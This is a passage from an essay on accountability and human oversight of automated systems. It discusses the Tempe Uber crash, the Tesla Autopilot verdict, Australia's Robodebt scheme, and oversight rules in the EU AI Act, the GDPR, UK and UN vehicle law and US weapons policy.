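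Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could hardly have known that anything was wrong, because the machine displayed an error as if it had not delivered the dose. Operators are probably at greater risk of blame when an accident makes news immediately and they could visibly have done something to prevent it.

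Elish draws on official reports and American press coverage of a few accidents, so she shows that this happens but not how often. The operators in these accidents did make real mistakes, but she objects that the mistakes of managers, designers and regulators received much less attention.

### Uber in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a hard case for everyone in this debate, because both the company and the operator did badly. Elish wrote about it before the NTSB published its final report in November 2019.

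Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

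The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it. She looked up roughly a second before the crash. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It said Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with their predictable loss of attention. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars some months before the crash, and its managers rarely reviewed the video of operators at work. The NTSB also mentioned that Herzberg was impaired by drugs when she crossed and that Arizona's oversight of testing was inadequate.

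According to Elish, the Tempe police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault. A year later, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

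Matthias's argument does not explain what happened in Tempe. Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay and the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks, and they could have foreseen that someone would cross a road elsewhere. Smart and colleagues identify several ways developers can be at fault, including failing to account for objects that the sensors may misidentify, translating human goals badly into software, and not running tests they should have run. Uber seems to have made all of these mistakes.

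The system also failed the tracking condition, since a person in the road is a reason to brake and the car did not respond to her in time. But the system probably met the tracing condition, because people at Uber understood how the car worked and that it relied on its operator.

Elish's idea fits better, though not perfectly. Vasquez was the only person who faced a criminal charge, but she deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she had a working brake. It is troubling that the criminal law had no comparable way of reaching the people who had left the car dependent on one person's attention, which decades of research on vigilance would have led them to expect to lapse. Each of them had made only part of that decision, and none of them was in the car.

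### How people divide the blame

In experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a second driver who could step in shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise did. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards defects in cars that share control with a driver.

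Peng Liu and Yong Du, by contrast, reported in *Risk Analysis* in 2022 that people tended to blame automation and its creators more than a human driver for comparable crashes. The wording of a story may affect the answers, and people who read a paragraph about an imaginary crash have much less information than a jury. It is therefore too early to say whether people generally blame the human or the machine. The finding of Awad and colleagues is more relevant to supervised automation, because a crash in a supervised car usually involves failures by both the system and the person who was supposed to catch its error.

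A Florida jury faced this situation in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, a level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

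Tesla's publicity had long sent mixed messages. Elish quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2015 that the company's steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but he also insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

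This outcome is some evidence against the fear that the nearest person always takes all the blame. The jury blamed the driver most but also held the manufacturer responsible, even though the driver had admitted he was careless. One verdict can't show how juries usually behave, and many similar claims never reach a verdict.

How courts divide fault also affects how much a company has reason to spend on safety. Suppose a carmaker could spend $10 million on a camera system that detects inattentive drivers and would prevent $15 million of harm. Installing it would save the company money if it had to pay for all the harm, but not if courts put two-thirds of the fault on drivers, because the company would then expect to pay only $5 million for that harm. Punitive damages can change this calculation. In *Benavides*, they raised the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million, more than the victims'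 total compensation.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation removes people from a process that needed their judgement. The software mostly divided one number by another and used no machine learning.

Welfare recipients in Australia report their income every fortnight, while the tax office records it by the year. When the two did not match, government staff used to examine the case and could ask employers for pay records. From 2015, the government automated most of this work. It wrote to recipients asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

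Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and then correctly claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, when she actually earned nothing. Anyone who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The same court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

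A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes found many people responsible. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would probably require a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet left this out. She found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also criticised senior officials who kept the scheme going despite repeated warnings, and referred a number of people to other authorities in a sealed chapter.

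Consequences for individuals came slowly. In 2024, an inquiry by the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The service could no longer penalize those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

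This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the officials understood the calculation and could have stopped it. It also wasn't a moral crumple zone, since the scheme had almost no overseers to absorb the blame. Most of the burden fell on the recipients, who had to prove that they did not owe the money. The government had good reason to recover money that people owed, but the scheme failed the tracking condition because its software responded to average income, which for many people had little to do with what they owed.

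### How accountability erodes

In all of these cases, somebody had made the decisions that mattered, but it was hard to find out who had known what and then hold them responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. Knowledge gaps may be more common in practice.

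Decisions about a complex system are often spread among so many people that each can blame someone else. Elish takes this point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called it "the problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example. Its programmers and executives had each contributed to the overdoses, which made it hard to see how much any one of them was responsible for. Adding an overseer to a system gives the others another person to blame.

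Records can also be missing or hard to get. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash. An expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, which had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyers blamed clumsiness and denied that the company had hidden anything. Holmes found that Australian officials habitually left unwelcome legal advice in draft, so that it never became the department's formal position.

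Sometimes the records exist but nobody can explain the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that this becomes harder to give as systems become more complex. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to the tenth of a second because it had the car's logs and the authority to question Uber's staff. Most people who receive a wrong decision from a machine have no such investigator. Robodebt's calculation was simple, but many recipients still could not find out how the government had arrived at their debt.

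### When a person in the loop helps

Whether an overseer strengthens accountability depends on what they can do. A Robodebt caseworker with the time to obtain payslips and the authority to cancel a debt would have caught many of the errors, and could have told recipients how the government had calculated their debts. An employee asked to approve 20,000 letters in a 40-hour week would have had about seven seconds for each. The letters would have been no more accurate, but the department could have said that a person had approved each one.

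The same test applies to a driver or a safety operator. It is fair to blame an overseer who had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm and neglected to use them. If hardly anyone could do the job well for long, the blame should extend to whoever designed it. Vasquez's case has elements of both.

Having a human overseer can also weaken accountability if investigators look no further than that person. Investigators can usually show that a driver looked away, because a camera recorded it. To find out why a company removed the second operator, they need internal emails and interviews with people who have good lawyers. The NTSB did this work in Tempe, but a police force investigating an ordinary crash rarely has the means to.

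People can be accountable for a system without being in its loop. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that in computer security, other machines can take over much of the checking, but people must keep authority over the system's goals, the power to halt it as a last resort, and accountability for the results. A company could put this into practice by naming an executive who approves each release, records the known risks and has the authority to withdraw the system. That executive would have weeks to study the evidence, rather than the seconds an operator has. The company would also find it much harder to claim afterwards that nobody had made the decision.

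Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. Smart and colleagues find the case for this compelling in some situations and cite the legal scholar David Vladeck's reasons: victims who did nothing wrong get paid, the producer can spread the cost through its prices, and nobody has to fund a long dispute about fault. But strict liability also lets a company pay without explaining what went wrong. A family might receive a cheque within weeks and never learn why the car did not stop, and engineers at other companies would not find out either.

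## Laws and rules that require human control

Lawmakers have responded to the case for human control with three kinds of legal duty. A law can require a capable human overseer, hold a company legally responsible for a system that has none, or forbid a particular use. The European Union mainly requires overseers for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Britain is making companies legally responsible for self-driving cars, and many governments want to forbid some weapons that choose their own targets.

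### Capable overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI used as a safety component in some products. Providers, which develop a system, have different duties from deployers, which use it.

The Act's rule on oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in its current form, closely follows the argument for human control. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, in particular where they "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include testing.

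Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, allows some risk to remain. A provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. The article gives no figures, so a company selling credit software might decide that the software may wrongly reject 2% of reliable borrowers. A regulator who disagreed would have to argue that 2% was inappropriate for the software's purpose.

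Providers must analyse only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, plus any discovered after release. Article 72 is therefore important because it requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions systems that keep learning while in use as one reason for this monitoring.

Under Article 14, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

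- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers several of the conditions for a successful takeover, including a working override and a safe fallback, but it sets no minimum response time for overseers and leaves out practice with rare failures. These omissions matter a great deal for someone who has to approve a decision every few seconds, though perhaps not much for a recruiter with a week to read applications.

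The AI Act's duty on automation bias is also modest, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also think the duty will be difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it has little influence over a deployer that expects its staff to clear 500 cases a day. An inspector would struggle to prove that one of those employees was unaware of the risk.

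Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties are important because even if the provider builds a stop button, only the employer can decide whether staff will get into trouble for pressing it. According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, firms asked about their overseers tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

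Under Article 14, a deployer of a system that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less protection if the same blurred face misleads both people. National or EU law can treat the second check as disproportionate for police and border authorities and exempt them from it, although a mistaken match could lead to an arrest.

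### Most of these duties have not started

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them by adopting a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some guidance already exists, including a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

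Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But the postponed sections contain both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that providers have to monitor, so Article 72 seems unlikely to have any practical effect before December 2027.

Older systems are mostly exempt from the new requirements. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before the deadline can keep selling the same program without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may be more limited than it seems, since companies often change their software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

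Very little of the Act applies to cars and aircraft, so Article 14 does not directly govern a driverless taxi. The Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into each sector's laws. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems.

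### When a human decision is only nominal

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions made without people. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

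The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, routine approval does not count as human involvement if the employee has no real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from Schufa, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, the National Law Review reports. It rejected Schufa's argument that the agency only calculated scores and that lenders made their own decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation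 that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A German court then had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility because someone else signed the decision, but its test is how much a score influences decisions, not how well anyone reviews the score. A careful loan officer who checks every file might agree with an accurate score 98% of the time. One who overruled a quarter of low scores at random would depend on the scores less and make worse decisions. A high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate, but to find out whether the reviews are useful, an investigator would also have to look at cases in which the score was wrong.

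Article 22 may change. In a separate bill, the European Commission proposed that the article should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this and later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the change had disappeared from a draft discussed by member states. The draft is not final, so the proposal could return.

### Companies that answer for the driving

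In 2018 the US Department of Transportation stopped assuming that an automated vehicle needs a human driver, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe. Many states continued to require a human driver. If a car has no driver, someone else has to be responsible for how it drives.

Before a car can legally count as self-driving under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise it and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for its behaviour. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but remains responsible for such things as insurance and seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. The car must be able to cope safely if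 the user doesn't respond. Cars designed to travel without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator.

Uber's operator in Tempe would not have had this immunity, because she was supervising a test car that nobody had authorised. The Act protects users of a system that a regulator has accepted as able to drive without their attention. It also restricts marketing that could make people think an ordinary driver-assistance system is self-driving. Critics often say Tesla's marketing does this.

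The authorised company doesn't face the ordinary criminal penalties for drivers, but the government can fine it, require it to correct a fault or compensate people, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and senior managers can also be liable. A rule like this would have given Cruise's managers a stronger reason to tell regulators at once that their car had dragged a pedestrian. Under an earlier British law, the car's insurer pays victims before any dispute about fault is settled, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

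The government must write its safety principles with the aim of making cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, but crash statistics alone can't show that a car meets it, because nobody records careful drivers' mileage. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

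United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve vehicles, require both a responsible company and a capable person. UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads, now at speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour. The car has to check that the driver is available, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop in or beside its lane. That is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, and the emergency stop provides a fallback for drivers who take longer.

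A broader draft UN regulation would also cover cars that never need a driver. A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote that June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, show that their organisations manage safety properly, and report problems once their cars are in use.

California has dealt with the narrower problem of traffic violations by cars with no driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has let officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate or restrict the company's permit. The notice carries no fine, but it may be a stronger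 penalty than a ticket if the department is willing to act, since losing the right to operate its whole fleet would harm a company far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

### Weapons and outright bans

The EU forbids some uses of AI even if a company provides human oversight. From 2 December 2026, for instance, it bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. It also bars police from using AI to predict, from profiling alone, who will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. The effect of that ban depends on whether officers actually make such an assessment.

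US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A January 2023 revision kept the phrase. The directive applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but not to operations in cyberspace.

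Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the US prefers "judgment" to "control" because "control" might suggest that a person must guide the weapon continuously. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's override, from indirect control, which comes from having good reason to trust the system's performance. The directive relies mostly on indirect control, requiring rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic tests and operator training. It also keeps some direct control, since a weapon that can't carry out an attack as its operator intended must break off or prompt the operator for further instructions.

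Indirect control is only as good as the testing, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, although the Pentagon can waive those reviews in an urgent military need. The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, which lets the same policy cover a system that intercepts missiles within seconds and one that searches for vehicles for hours, but also makes violations hard to identify.

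Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Many want a treaty that bans weapons nobody can adequately control and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on what they can target, how long they can operate and where. Some of these limits would work even if the supervisor noticed nothing, just as a spending cap on a software agent would.

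In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting further talks, with three against and 15 abstaining. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot impose a treaty on the countries that object. The convention's expert group has a mandate to draft elements of an agreement for the review conference in November 2026. Any new rules the conference agrees on will bind only the countries that accept them.

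### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest they do badly. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed and controversial systems without fixing them, and let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to frontline staff.

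In 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company that made it kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped make the score legally acceptable, but nobody had to show that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

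Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without their approval.

Institutional oversight would probably have made Australia's Robodebt scheme harder to introduce, since officials would have had to defend income averaging in public. But it might not have stopped the scheme. The Australian cabinet did review it, but the proposal it received left out the most important legal advice. Oversight also takes time, and an agency that waits for approval keeps using its existing process, which may be worse.

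Practitioners share some of Green's doubts. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea". Defenders of the duty mostly reply that it should be narrower and that somebody should measure whether it works. Ghanem rejects a blanket requirement and wants any rule to allow for what machines can do alone. In the final of a 2025 US government contest that prohibited human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 security flaws planted in software. Ghanem would base the level of autonomy on an action's consequences, reversibility and urgency, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker might interfere.

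Green's criticism also applies less to a right of appeal than to routine review. A reviewer who has only the information the software used has little chance of knowing when it is wrong, but someone who contests a decision may bring new information, such as the payslips that could disprove a Robodebt claim. The GDPR lets people contest decisions in some cases, but this only helps those who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

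### What counts as compliance

None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch:

| Rule | Main evidence of compliance | Does it test whether overseers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers | Risk assessments, test results, technical documents and a monitoring plan | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, deployers | Competent overseers with training and authority, and logs | No |
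| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with real influence over the decision | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Approval tests of the car | No, though the car checks that the driver is available |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally, and information on incidents | No, the company answers for the car |
| California's notices | Police reports of traffic violations | No, there is no driver to test |
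| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon tests, operator training and senior review | Realistic tests may reveal it, but there is no required catch rate |

The AI Act could support a stronger demand. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that a system meets several requirements, including Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee it "effectively". A regulator could reasonably ask a provider to measure how many errors its test users catch. But the Act doesn't explicitly require this, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor, so companies that sell hiring or credit software will assess their own systems.

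A checklist can show that a lender's reviewers have attended a course and have an override button. To measure how well they correct errors, an experimenter would plant wrong decisions in their normal work and count how many they correct. If a reviewer corrects 27 of 30, their true correction rate is probably between 73% and 98%. If they correct nine, it is probably between 15% and 49%. Thirty planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a reviewer in name only.

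The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, or the reviewers will be unusually alert. If the software makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 applications, 30 planted errors have to be spread over 30,000 applications. A lender that handles 1,000 a month would need two and a half years, so several lenders using the same software might have to pool their results.

Reviewers may also find planted errors easier to spot than the software's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate for a system's real errors by the miss rate for errors planted independently. A ratio of one means the reviewer finds both equally well. The radiologist in the earlier example, who missed half of the software's errors but only a tenth of the planted ones, would have a ratio of five. A company could reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its software has made. The monitoring required by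 Article 72 should eventually supply some of these, but only those that somebody has noticed.
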